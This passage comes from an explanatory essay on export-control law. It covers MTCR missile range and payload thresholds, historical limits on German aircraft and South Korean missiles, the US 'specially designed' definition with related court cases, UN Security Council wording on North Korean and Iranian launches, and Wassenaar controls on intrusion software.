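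Real missiles raise the same problem. Bowen lists the Soviet Scud-B's range as 280 km, while Karako calls the Scud the only widely exported ballistic missile over the threshold in 1987. Both are right, because the 280 km figure applies to a warhead of nearly a ton, and the missile can fly farther with a lighter one.

China made a similar missile for export, the M-11, also with a range of 280 km, and denied that it exceeded the MTCR's limits. American officials replied that with a smaller warhead it would fly more than 300 km and still carry over 500 kg. In 1994, in return for an end to American sanctions over M-11 sales to Pakistan, China accepted the principle of "inherent capability", which means that the MTCR covers any missile able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever its maker advertises or demonstrates. This settled the dispute over whether the M-11 exceeded the limits, but Bowen describes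 reports by August 1996 that China was helping Pakistan build a factory for the missile.

### Limits on German aircraft, 1922 to 1926

Governments limited the performance of civilian products long before they worried about space rockets. The Treaty of Versailles prohibited Germany from having an air force, and the Allies feared that it would build bombers and call them airliners. When they let German firms resume building civil aircraft in 1922, they set rules for distinguishing civil aircraft from military ones. An aeroplane counted as military if it could fly faster than 170 km/h at 2,000 metres, climb above 4,000 metres, or carry a useful load of more than 600 kg, including crew. Any single-seater with an engine of more than 60 horsepower also counted as military, and another rule limited fuel.

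German manufacturers took the forbidden work abroad. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, Rohrbach set up in Denmark, and Junkers opened factories in Russia and Sweden. Junkers fitted its three-engined airliner with weaker engines for the German market and built more powerful versions, including a bomber, at its Swedish plant. The rules held back aircraft production inside Germany, but German designers kept learning to build large aircraft.

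Once Germany regained control of its airspace in 1923, it also retaliated by applying the same limits to foreign airliners, which disrupted French routes to eastern Europe. In May 1926 the Paris air agreement removed the performance limits on civil aircraft but kept the ban on military ones.

The Allies' aircraft limits lasted four years, whereas the MTCR's figures have been in use since 1987. One likely reason is that the Allies picked speeds and loads close to what good aircraft could do in 1922, so ordinary progress soon made the limits absurdly low. The Pentagon group based its figures on the weight of a bomb and the size of a battlefield, which change much more slowly than engines do. The MTCR also restricts what suppliers sell but leaves other countries free to build their own rockets, which gives them less reason to resent it, although many still did.

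### South Korea's missile limits

South Korea, whose geography the 300 km figure was based on, spent two decades under a stricter limit. In 1979 it agreed with the United States not to develop missiles with a payload above 500 kg or a range above 180 km, the distance the two governments thought it needed for its defence. In return it got American parts and technology.

North Korea kept building longer-range missiles, and South Korea wanted to respond. Karako's CSIS paper dates the increase to 300 km to 1997, but that autumn Bowen described the talks as still stalled over American demands for transparency in South Korea's missile programme. The United States and South Korea reached an agreement in January 2001, and South Korea joined the MTCR that March. The range limit rose to 800 km in 2012, while the payload limit stayed at 500 kg. The two countries' presidents agreed to remove the payload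 limit in 2017, and the two countries ended the remaining restrictions in 2021.

The restrictions also affected satellites. Under American pressure, South Korea pledged in 1991 not to acquire space launchers, and it complained in the 1990s that the 1979 understanding was holding back its civilian rocket programme. It later bought the first stage of its Naro launcher from Russia. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) blames American policy for driving allies, including South Korea, to Russian suppliers. Limits on solid fuel in South Korea's civilian launchers remained until 2020.

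South Korea accepted a 180 km limit on the range of its missiles for more than twenty years, even though a hostile neighbour had longer-range ones, because it valued what the United States offered in exchange. Such a bargain weakens as a country learns to make the parts itself. Karako treats this history as proof that a limit gives way once a country badly wants the weapon. That seems to explain why the limit ended, but not why it lasted so long.

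### How officials turned a presumption into a ban

The MTCR's Guidelines include an assurance that they are "not designed to impede national space programs or international cooperation in such programs", provided that the programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, the condition cancels the assurance, because nearly all launcher technology could contribute to a missile. The assurance's effect therefore depends on how officials apply it, and Wilson and Swope complain that American officials generally didn't apply it.

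American export policy became less strict, on paper, in September 1993. Until then the United States had applied a presumption of denial to exports of all MTCR items, even to members. The Clinton administration began to consider exports for members' peaceful space programmes case by case, partly to attract countries such as Brazil to the regime. Bowen reports that critics accused the administration of turning the regime into a "missile supermarket".

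Actual practice was much stricter. Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the MTCR from 1991 to 2006, writes in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the 1993 policy was not to encourage "new" launch programmes even in member countries. "New" meant programmes the United States had not supported before 1987. In general, the United States exported only for the European Space Agency's launchers and Japan's.

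Breaking Defense's *New Biden MTCR policy will free long-range missile tech, space launcher sales* (2025) lists more permitted buyers than Van Diepen does: the other six founding members, and India from 2005. But it also quotes a former official who complained that Washington was refusing to sell Britain and Australia stages for liquid-fuelled launchers while helping them with nuclear-powered submarines. Britain was a founding member, so Van Diepen's shorter list is probably more accurate.

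None of this required amending the Guidelines, which allow a member to refuse any export. Officials also have an incentive to refuse. They may well face an inquiry for approving a part that later turns up in a missile, but rarely for turning down an ally's request. Written criteria for approval would give officials who approve exports some protection. For example, the criteria might require the recipient to have its own export controls and no programme for weapons of mass destruction.

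### The changes of 2025 and 2026

President Biden's memorandum of 3 January 2025 tried to reverse the habit by telling officials to consider launcher exports case by case for "select and vetted partner space programs", whether run by governments or companies. Van Diepen reads it as also covering some countries outside the MTCR. According to the White House, it still excludes complete factories for Category I systems and keeps the general policy against supporting Category I military missiles in non-member countries.

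The administration didn't publish the memorandum or a list of the partners, so exporters had to guess which countries were on the list and couldn't plan around it. Wilson and Swope inferred that Australia and Britain qualified, and perhaps India, where the national security adviser had announced the change.

Exporters also depend on detailed regulations, which have changed more slowly. In October 2024, the Commerce Department ended licence requirements for certain spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and Britain, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Space Export Control Rules Offer Regulatory Relief* (2024). The State Department, which controls exports of military goods, published only a proposal. Companies objected that its limits on launch and satellite technology seemed arbitrary and ignored what foreign competitors already sold. In his 2026 CSIS commentary, Wilson judged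 that the new approach was still largely missing from the regulations space firms must follow.

The next attempt is due by 18 December 2026. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (White House, 2026), signed on 20 August, gives the State and Commerce Departments 120 days to update export policies and controls for space transportation, with the aim of opening up sales to allies and partners. They must repeat the update every two years, which is sensible because the technology changes quickly. But they need only update the rules "as appropriate" and consistently with non-proliferation interests, so a very modest revision would comply.

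By 5 December neither department appeared to have published the revised launch rules. Canada would have to wait until mid-December to learn its export status, according to Boucher's *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open* (2026). On 3 December, The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) reported a separate State Department plan to exempt defence items of low sensitivity from case-by-case licensing. Complete launchers are among the most sensitive items on the MTCR's list, so the exemption is unlikely to help their makers much.

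### Did the regime slow anyone down?

Ten years into the MTCR, Bowen concluded that it had dramatically slowed the spread of missiles by making them more expensive and politically harder to pursue. One of the better examples is Argentina's Condor II, which Argentina described as a satellite launcher. In 1988, American intelligence found that the project ultimately aimed to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. Many West European firms had sold it technology, including some from countries already in the MTCR. The members then tightened their controls, the United States applied pressure, and in 1990 Argentina announced the end of the project.

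An embargo certainly delayed Brazil's civilian launcher, the VLS, but it can't have been the only obstacle. The United States persuaded France not to supply rocket engine technology, and Bowen reports that the restrictions brought the VLS almost to a standstill. Brazil reportedly still obtained some guidance technology on the black market. In 1995 Brazil gave up its military missile projects and joined the MTCR, on terms that let it keep the VLS and buy parts for it. Even then, the rocket never reached orbit. Two launches failed, and in 2003 a third rocket exploded on its pad and killed 21 people.

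Henry Sokolski, then the Pentagon's head of non-proliferation policy, took part in the negotiations with South Africa and described them in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993). In September 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on South Africa for importing missile technology from Israel. President de Klerk telephoned President Bush within 48 hours to object, and a senior State Department official offered to lift the sanctions if South Africa used its launcher only for peaceful purposes and let inspectors in. Sokolski and others got the offer withdrawn. They flew to Cape Town and said that the United States would support South Africa's membership of the MTCR only if South Africa abandoned the launcher.

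Over dinner the foreign minister, Pik Botha, asked what his country would get in exchange. Sokolski replied that ending the rocket programme would free up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 trained engineers. The Americans also supplied RAND's analysis of how unprofitable new launchers were. Botha's government stopped subsidising the project, which then spent a year looking for European customers and found practically none. Officials at the International Monetary Fund hinted that new loans would be difficult while the spending continued. On 30 June 1993 Botha announced that the programme was over.

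Sokolski was describing a success of his own, so his account calls for some caution, but it barely mentions refusals to export parts. In his account, the MTCR mattered because it provided grounds for sanctions and was a group worth joining, and South Africa's shortage of money was also a large factor. Bowen mentions the same two motives: membership promised better access to sensitive technology, and the government had concluded that the launcher would not be profitable.

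The regime seems to have worked best on countries that wanted Western loans, markets and approval. It failed with North Korea, which went on selling Scuds to Iran and Syria despite sanctions because the sales earned hard currency and it had little other trade to lose. It also failed with India and Israel, which had acquired much of what they needed before 1987, though Bowen thinks India would have got much further without the embargo. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were all changing their political systems at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the regime's apparent success there was due to export controls.

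### The argument over reform

Karako accepts that the presumption of denial did "tremendous good" in its day. He argues that it worked because the United States and its allies dominated the technology and could concentrate on a narrow problem, the spread of Scud-type missiles to Soviet clients. Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, now supply Russia. Refusing to sell to friendly countries has encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own industries, and China sells drones without the conditions the United States attaches. In his CSIS paper, Karako proposes keeping the no-undercut policy and the Annex, as a list of what to withhold from hostile states, but replacing the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies.

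His evidence is strongest for drones. Ukraine was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in 2022, and he blames the MTCR for the absence of American ones. Large space rockets have far fewer sellers. South Korea's purchase of a Russian rocket stage supports his argument in that market, but one example doesn't show that denying exports generally backfires.

Van Diepen replies that the relaxation will hurt the American firms it is meant to help, because exporting parts and know-how will build up foreign competitors. He also expects other suppliers to claim the same discretion and sell to friendly countries, especially by labeling the sales as space launch. Russia is an MTCR member, and the December 2026 reports of its engineers developing launchers with Iran describe the kind of sale he expected. The reports don't show that American policy encouraged this work, and Russia had enough reasons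 of its own to do it.

Van Diepen's more original objection is that the 2025 policy is inconsistent with earlier Western arguments. For decades Western governments opposed launchers in Iran and North Korea on the ground that space rockets and ballistic missiles are interchangeable. The new policy lets the United States support some non-members' space rockets while still refusing to support their military missiles. Van Diepen thinks this undermines the argument and makes it harder for Washington to get other countries to oppose such launchers. Sokolski was blunter, telling Breaking Defense that the government was free to share dangerous technology with countries it liked, but shouldn't present this as non-proliferation.

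Wilson and Swope would meet the objection by rewriting the threshold. They want members to treat commercial launchers bound for allies without weapons of mass destruction differently from ballistic missiles, and liquid-fuelled launchers differently from solid-fuelled ones. The fuel distinction has some technical merit, since the 500 kg test ignores how quickly a crew can ready a rocket, but it would need an exception for storable liquid fuels. If the members can't agree on such changes, Wilson and Swope want the United States to act alone, as it did later in 2025 when it reclassified large military drones.

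## Writing a design test: what "specially designed" catches and misses

A design test can separate a satellite launcher from a missile, which a capability threshold cannot do. That seems fairer to civilian firms, but the outcome depends on a few words of legal text and on what engineers intended, perhaps decades before anyone applied for a licence.

### Three terms in the MTCR's Annex

The MTCR Annex defines three main terms that tie an item to a weapon. The narrowest is "specially designed", which covers an item only if its development gave it unique properties for a predetermined purpose. For example, equipment specially designed for a missile must have "no other function or use".

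"Designed or modified" covers an item developed or altered for a particular application, even if it has other uses. The Annex's example is a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but can also handle corrosive fluids other than propellant. The broadest term, "usable in" or "capable of", covers any item suitable for a particular purpose, even if nobody designed or modified it for that purpose. For example, any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" operating in a guidance system.

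A pump can therefore fall inside or outside the rule depending on the term, although nothing about the pump has changed.

| Pump | "Specially designed" for a missile | "Designed or modified" for a missile | "Usable in" a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed for a missile, no other use | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Developed for a missile, also works in a chemical plant | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
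| Developed for a chemical plant, also works in a missile | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The drafters used "specially designed" for the factories that make Category I rockets, "designed or modified" for some of the equipment that produces fibres, and "usable" for complete subsystems such as rocket stages. They seem to have chosen broader terms where controls would affect less civilian trade, since many workshops own machines that could make a missile part but few buyers want a large rocket stage. The broader term also catches stages designed for civilian use. Indian engineers designed the SLV-3 motor to launch satellites, so a control would have covered it only if it applied to all stages usable in missiles, not just those designed for them.

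"Specially designed" is easy to escape, because a firm that builds a valve purely for missiles only has to find one other use for it. "Designed or modified" covers the valve even if it has other uses, but officials then need to know its history. For software, the Annex separately defines "modified" as intentionally changed to be fit for a specified purpose, and governments use similar wording for hacking tools.

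### Why the United States replaced the older wording

Until October 2013, American dual-use rules defined "specially designed" only for missile items, so exporters of everything else had to interpret the term themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), which introduced a new definition, reports that some firms applied the MTCR's narrow meaning to everything they sold. Others assumed that a part modified for a military product escaped control if it performed no better than an uncontrolled part, and still others treated any part changed even trivially for a controlled product as specially designed. A cautious firm could therefore apply for a licence to export goods that its competitor shipped without one.

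One dispute over the meaning of "specially designed" lasted some twenty years. Two Americans had exported a control panel to India for a hot isostatic press, a machine that squeezes materials at high temperature and can help make missile parts. Prosecutors had to show that the panel was "specially designed" for a press that needed a licence. After the trial, the judge acquitted the defendants because the term was too vague, but in 2004 an appeals court disagreed and threw out the acquittal. A later ruling, *US v. Walter Lachman*, mentions a 1975 note that was perhaps the best evidence for the defence. The note came from COCOM, the body through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War, and explained "specially designed" as meaning equipment "used solely for a particular purpose".

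The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected that meaning as too weak to protect national security. A military aircraft may be unable to fly without a part that is simple and has several uses. The government also needed a workable term because, as part of a wider reform, it was moving less sensitive military goods, beginning with aircraft and engine parts, from the State Department's US Munitions List to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Officials couldn't name every part of a military aircraft, so they needed a general entry for unnamed parts "specially designed" for one. They wanted a test that would lead ten people with the same facts to the same answer.

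### How the American definition works

The new definition deliberately covers too much, then excludes what doesn't need control. Officials call these steps the "catch" and "release". They adopted this approach because they found it easier to describe what the term should exclude than what it should include.

One catch clause applies to any item that, as a result of its development, has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in a control list entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* explains this with a garage door opener. One list entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal, and someone could wire it to a charge, but it has a short range and fairly simple encoding. The clause doesn't catch it because its developers gave it no properties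 special to detonation. The clause would catch a transmitter with a longer range, advanced encoding to prevent interference, and signals specific to blasting caps.

The other catch clause is much broader. It covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software, however insignificant, "for use in or with" an item on either control list. Some companies wanted the "peculiarly responsible" standard for parts as well. Officials refused, partly because the standard left too much room for judgement and partly because it would miss simple parts that keep sophisticated weapons running.

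Six releases then narrow the result. An "ordinary" product here is one that is on neither control list, or that the Commerce Department controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, its lightest tier of control.

1. Official ruling. The government has already classified the part as something other than specially designed. An exporter can also ask for such a ruling on a new part, which requires the Commerce, State and Defense Departments to agree.
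2. Simple hardware. The part is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder. Its shape, material and original purpose make no difference.
3. Equivalence to an ordinary part. The part has the same function and performance as one used in an ordinary product that is or was in production, and the same or "equivalent" form and fit. "Equivalent" means that the maker changed its form only to make it fit. The reason for developing the part is irrelevant.
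4. Development for both markets. The developers knew that the part would go into controlled products and also into ordinary ones.
5. Development for general use. The developers had no particular product in mind, such as the F/A-18 fighter, and no type of product either, such as aircraft.
6. Development for the least sensitive products. The developers knew that the part would go only into unlisted products, or into unlisted products and ones in the lightest tier.

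A part that meets any one of the releases is not "specially designed." The releases do not apply to complete products or materials, so the "peculiarly responsible" clause is the only test for them.

The equivalence release matters most for old military technology. A part developed for a fighter jet stops being specially designed when a part with the same function, performance and fit goes into an ordinary product on the market. A company could presumably free a military part from these controls by building it into its own civilian product. The government can prevent this by naming the part on a control list, because the releases don't apply to list entries that don't use the words "specially designed".

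### One fuel pump through the whole sequence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describes two versions of a fuel pump. In both, the maker starts with a pump for a civil aircraft in the lightest tier of control and adapts it for a military aircraft. In the first version, the maker changes the pump's shape to fit the available space. In the second, it also uses stronger materials so the pump works at a higher pressure.

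The exporter first checks whether any entry describes the pump itself. Suppose none does, leaving only the general entry for parts specially designed for military aircraft. Both pumps are for use in a listed aircraft, so the broad catch clause covers them. The releases for official rulings and simple hardware don't apply, because neither pump has a ruling and a pump isn't simple hardware. The reshaped pump qualifies for the equivalence release because it does the same job as well as the original and its form has changed only for fit. The high-pressure pump doesn't qualify because its performance has changed.

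For the high-pressure pump, the result now depends on what its developers knew. The general-use release fails because they knew the pump was for aircraft, and the release for the least sensitive products fails too. The release for both markets applies if they also expected to sell the pump to airliner manufacturers, provided the airliners count as ordinary products and the company can prove the plan. If they built it only for the military aircraft, that release also fails, and the pump is specially designed and subject to the controls on military aircraft parts.

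That result can change. If an airliner manufacturer starts producing an ordinary aircraft with the same high-pressure pump, the equivalence release will apply. The pump sold to the military customer will then no longer be specially designed, even though its maker has not changed it.

### What proves a designer's intent

An exporter can use the releases that depend on what the developers knew only if it has documents from the time of development. The State Department uses a nearly identical definition for its arms list. The version in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, gives concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications, and contracts as examples. The documents must establish what the developers knew "in their totality", so one helpful sentence in a brochure probably won't outweigh a contract with an air force.

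"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer it from evidence that people consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. An engineering firm therefore can't claim the general-use release by deliberately not asking why a missile manufacturer is paying for its research.

A part developed for both civilian and military markets keeps its release regardless of its first use, even if every customer turns out to be military. This gives companies some certainty, since a part's status won't change with each year's sales. It also makes the paperwork at the start of a project very important, and a firm with good lawyers will make sure its early marketing plans mention civilian customers.

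The rule is hardest on people who didn't develop the part. A reseller has to get the records from the developer, and records for a decades-old component may no longer exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises such exporters to try the equivalence release, which requires no development history. If the part doesn't qualify for that release either, it counts as specially designed, even if its developers intended it for tractors as well as tanks. The bureau acknowledged in 2013 that this was stricter than many exporters had thought.

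Companies had objected while the definition was still a draft. Hart's *ION Comments on "Specially Designed" Definition*, written for a firm that makes seismic equipment for oil and gas exploration, argued that exporters would still have to "investigate and divine the intentions of the original designer", which officials had said they aimed to avoid. The objection is fair for the releases that depend on development records, but not for the equivalence release, which officials widened in the final version by allowing changes made for fit.

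Hart also argued that the American definition couldn't be consistent with both the court's reading in the hot-press case and the MTCR's "no other function or use". The meanings do differ, and the American definition covers many parts that have other uses. But MTCR members can restrict more than the common list requires without breaking their commitments. The practical drawback is that the same pump may need an export licence in the United States but not in Germany.

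### A missile sensor in Boeing's airliners

If a rule doesn't adjust when a military part goes into civilian use, it can put civilian products under arms controls, as happened with a sensor called the QRS-11. The QRS-11 is a few centimetres across and measures how fast an object is turning. Its manufacturer developed it for the guidance system of the Maverick, an American air-to-ground missile, and later sold it for the standby flight instruments of airliners. The State Department still treated it as a military item. Under the department's rules, a product that contains a military part is itself subject to arms controls, so a Boeing passenger jet with the sensor on board needed an arms export licence.

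The State Department alleged that between 2000 and 2003 Boeing exported 94 airliners containing the sensor without licences, including 19 to China. The United States had banned arms exports to China since 1989. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle the charges. The government also moved sensors built into civil aircraft instruments to Commerce Department control, while loose sensors generally stayed under arms controls.

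The change makes sense in terms of conversion distance. Someone who wants a missile sensor is unlikely to buy an airliner to get one, but might well order spares. Under a similar MTCR rule, any system that includes a Category I item is also Category I, unless the item can't be separated, removed or copied. An airline mechanic can remove a sensor, so that exception wouldn't have helped Boeing. The 2013 definition might have, because airliners in production already used the QRS-11. But the equivalence release would have applied only if the sensor had been controlled under a general entry for unnamed parts, rather than an entry describing the sensor itself.

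### Could the exporters have known?

Two criminal cases under the pre-reform Munitions List raised the question of whether sellers can tell what a design test covers. In *USA v. Doli Pulungan* (2009), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Pulungan's conviction for trying to export 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia in 2007 without a licence. The list covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". A State Department official testified at trial that this model qualified, but wouldn't say what the specifications were or why the scope met them. The prosecution didn't produce the department's classification decision. The trial judge still told the jury to accept the classification, and sentenced Pulungan to 48 months in prison.

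Leupold asked the State Department about the scope and got an answer in 2003, but the public didn't learn of it until the trial. The appeals court compared keeping a classification in a drawer and taking it out only for a prosecution to the methods of "totalitarian régimes". It accepted that a list can't name every model, since manufacturers would just rename them, but suggested adding the models already tested to the published text as examples.

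The court overturned the conviction because the government hadn't proved that Pulungan knew the scopes required a licence. Plenty of evidence suggested he thought he was breaking some law. He had lied to associates about the quantity and destination, and was willing to pay $1,000 each for scopes that retailers sold for $700. But his notes and emails referred to an American arms embargo on Indonesia, which had ended in 2005. The court held that his intent to break the embargo didn't show that he knew about the licence requirement.

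The First Circuit's *US v. Wu* (2013) involved a much larger business. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of American electronics a year and sold nearly all of them in China. The goods included phase shifters, microchips that change the timing of a wave. The Munitions List covered electronic parts "specifically designed or modified" for use with listed military equipment, unless they were in normal commercial use.

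Government departments disagreed about these chips. The Commerce Department classified them as dual-use in February 2002. In August 2003 a Defense Department committee verbally told the manufacturer that they belonged under arms controls. Wu and Wei exported them in June 2006. The State Department did not rule that one of the two models was on the Munitions List until December 2007, and it certified to the court that the other was also on the list shortly before the trial.

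The defendants argued that nobody could have known what the words covered. The appeals court held that people like them could have. Wu presented himself as an expert on export compliance, suppliers had warned the company that the chips were subject to State Department controls, and the defendants could have sought an official ruling. The court also distinguished an unclear rule from a fact that is hard to prove. Prosecutors had to show that the chips were designed for military use with listed equipment and were not in normal commercial use, and a jury could decide both questions after hearing experts.

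However, the trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's later rulings. The appeals court overturned the convictions on the two phase-shifter counts because officials can't decide after an export that it was illegal and take the question away from the jury. It upheld 15 other counts against Wu and 11 against Wei.

Twelve of those counts against Wu concerned converters between digital and analogue signals. The dual-use list covered converters rated to work from −55°C to 125°C. Anyone could compare the manufacturer's ordering information with the regulation, and the defendants never seriously disputed the match. The jury had received a similarly faulty instruction about the converters, but the court was confident that a proper one would have led to the same verdict. The trial tested both a design rule and a performance limit, and only the convictions under the performance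 limit survived the appeal.

The courts accepted some uncertainty in the wording partly because the arms export law makes only "willful" violations a crime. This protects honest exporters from prison, but it also makes a vague rule hard to enforce against dishonest ones, since prosecutors have to prove what they knew. Companies have less protection against civil penalties such as Boeing's, because the government doesn't need to prove willfulness. Official rulings on individual products would help everyone if the government published them, but the First Circuit noted that the State Department never officially announces its rulings, in regulations or elsewhere.

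### Satellite launches and the Security Council's wording

The UN Security Council's resolutions on rockets contain similar distinctions between purpose and capability. Resolutions 1718 and 1874 apply to North Korea, and Resolutions 1929 and 2231 were written for Iran.

| Resolution | Country | Launches or missiles covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | North Korea | "launch of a ballistic missile" | Demand |
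| 1874 (2009) | North Korea | "any launch using ballistic missile technology" | Demand |
| 1929 (2010) | Iran | Missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches using ballistic missile technology | "shall not" |
| 2231 (2015) | Iran | Missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches using "such" technology | "called upon" |

The 2006 wording let North Korea argue that satellite launches were allowed. In April 2009 it launched a three-stage rocket and said that it had put a communications satellite into orbit. China and Russia were reluctant to treat a satellite launch as a violation, but the Council declared that the launch contravened Resolution 1718. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in May, the Council also changed the wording. Resolution 1874 covers such launches whatever the payload, because a satellite launcher uses the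 same technology as a missile.

A February 2012 agreement between the United States and North Korea lacked such wording. North Korea promised a moratorium on long-range missile launches, and about two weeks later announced that it would launch a satellite. American officials said they had warned that a satellite launch would break the deal, but North Korea maintained that it was not a missile launch, and the deal collapsed.

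North Korea also argues that the UN ban violates its right to explore space under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. But under the UN Charter, the obligation to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions prevails over other treaties. The clearer wording ended most of the argument about what the resolutions covered but didn't stop the launches. North Korea put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023.

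Resolution 1929 put Iran under a similar ban in 2010. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, replaced the ban with a much weaker provision. The Council had previously ordered Iran not to undertake certain activities, but now it only "called upon" Iran not to. It also inserted "designed to be" before "capable", which turned a capability threshold into a design test.

Iran argued that its satellite launches were allowed. It said that it had no nuclear weapons programme, so it couldn't have designed a missile to carry nuclear weapons. It also said that its launchers carried satellites for scientific and civilian purposes and therefore didn't use "such" technology. Finally, it argued that a call from the Council was not a legal prohibition.

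The United States, Britain, France and Germany disputed this in letters to the UN, notably after Iran launched a Simorgh rocket in July 2017. They argued that launchers share most of their technology with long-range missiles, and that a rocket able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km is inherently capable of delivering a nuclear weapon. In effect, they used the MTCR's threshold to interpret a design test. Russia replied that the MTCR's figures did not belong in the resolution and that nobody had produced evidence of a nuclear design. The Council never resolved the dispute.

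Iran and Russia read the text more accurately. If every rocket capable of carrying a nuclear weapon were also "designed to be capable" of it, the words "designed to be" would be redundant. The Western governments had the stronger argument about the technology, but they had accepted wording that didn't depend on it. The design test was also particularly hard to apply to a space rocket. The best evidence of a nuclear purpose would be a suitable re-entry vehicle or the mechanism that arms and detonates a warhead, and a satellite launcher has neither.

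Even this weaker request expired in October 2023. When the Simorgh put its three satellites into orbit in January 2024, no Security Council restriction on Iranian launches was in effect.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany told the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments under the nuclear deal. This started a 30-day procedure in Resolution 2231, known as snapback, which restores the earlier resolutions unless the Council votes to prevent it. The Council failed to pass a resolution preventing it and rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay. The Europeans and Americans say that Resolution 1929 and five others came back into force on the night of 27 September. Iran, Russia and China say that the three European governments had no right to use the procedure, that the old resolutions never returned, and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

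For governments that accept the return of Resolution 1929, the design test no longer applies. Iran may not launch a satellite on any rocket that uses ballistic missile technology, whatever its purpose, and other states must prevent the transfer of related technology and technical help. On that view, the work that Russian engineers are reportedly doing on Iranian launchers would put Russia in breach of the resolution as well, though Russia doesn't accept that it is in force.

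## Extending controls to software and published information

Resolution 1929 covers technical help as well as rocket parts, and help is much harder to stop. A country that sells a rocket motor gives up that motor and supplies the buyer with only one, while an engineer can teach many people to build motors and still keep the knowledge. Software spreads the same way, but faster, because it can be copied for almost nothing and used as soon as it arrives.

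An export licence makes sense when officials can check the buyer and hold up the goods. But software can leave the country by email, and once its author publishes it, there is no particular buyer to check and the government can't get the copies back. Controls on publication also make it harder for scientists and programmers to find mistakes by reading each other's work, a harm that controls on rocket motors don't cause. Drafters of export controls have generally responded by exempting software and information that anyone can already get.

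### What the MTCR leaves uncontrolled

The MTCR Annex controls missile software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. That could be a blueprint, an algorithm or a training course.

The exclusion for mass-market software applies if a supplier sells a program from stock without restriction, in a shop, by post, by telephone or online, and the buyer can install it without much help. A flight-simulation program on general sale might qualify even if some of its users design missiles. A company that vets its customers could lose the exclusion because vetting restricts sales, while a competitor that sells to anyone would keep it.

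Software and technology are "in the public domain" if someone has made them available without restricting their further dissemination, even if they are under copyright. Textbooks on rocket staging and published papers on guidance are therefore uncontrolled. The definition doesn't say whether first publication needs permission, although a control could have no effect after that. A further note limits the software exclusions to "general purpose, mass market" programs. Read literally, it keeps a specialised missile program under control even after its author has put it online, while a published paper explaining the same method is uncontrolled.

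The Annex also exempts basic scientific research from its controls on technology, but not from those on software. It defines this research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", so the exemption depends on the researcher's purpose, whether or not anyone publishes the results.

### Why governments listed hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 supplier states, has kept control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces its best-known software control, on "intrusion software", to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents. Campaigners pressed Britain to restrict the trade in these products, and in 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to add intrusion software to the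 lists.

In the same revision, the members raised a limit on computers from 3.0 to 8.0 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's record of changes. Nobody had a comparable number for spyware, so the drafters had to describe what it does. Under their definition, intrusion software is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data, or modify a program's "standard execution path" so that the device runs outside instructions.

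The members then controlled the equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, officials told campaigners that controlling it would have obstructed researchers and antivirus companies, who constantly send each other samples of malicious software. They said it might also have made a traveller with an infected laptop count as an exporter.

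Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* applies the text to products from FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments. The program hidden on a target's phone is intrusion software, so it needs no licence. The server that communicates with it does need one, as do the operator's console and the equipment that inserts the program into an ordinary download.

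Wassenaar's general exclusions, much like the MTCR's, removed a lot from the control. Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computers, was exempt because anyone could get it. So was the cheap spyware that people buy to watch their spouses or children, though some countries regulate its sale under other laws. Anderson nevertheless thought the control was well aimed, because professional spyware works only while antivirus companies can't obtain it. Its makers therefore avoid selling it openly, so the exemptions are of little use to them. They also have to keep supplying updates and support, which gives them a way to notice if a customer passes the system on.

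Others doubted that malware could be clearly distinguished from its tools. Just Security, a law and policy website, asked whether the code that installs a malicious program is separate from the program, and when a line of code is "specially designed" to install spyware rather than other software.

### The American proposal of 2015

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to carry out the 2013 decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and exempted little beyond exports for the US government. It would have removed the exception for mass-market software. Officials would by default have denied a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit a flaw still unknown to the software's maker.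 They could also have demanded the relevant source code.

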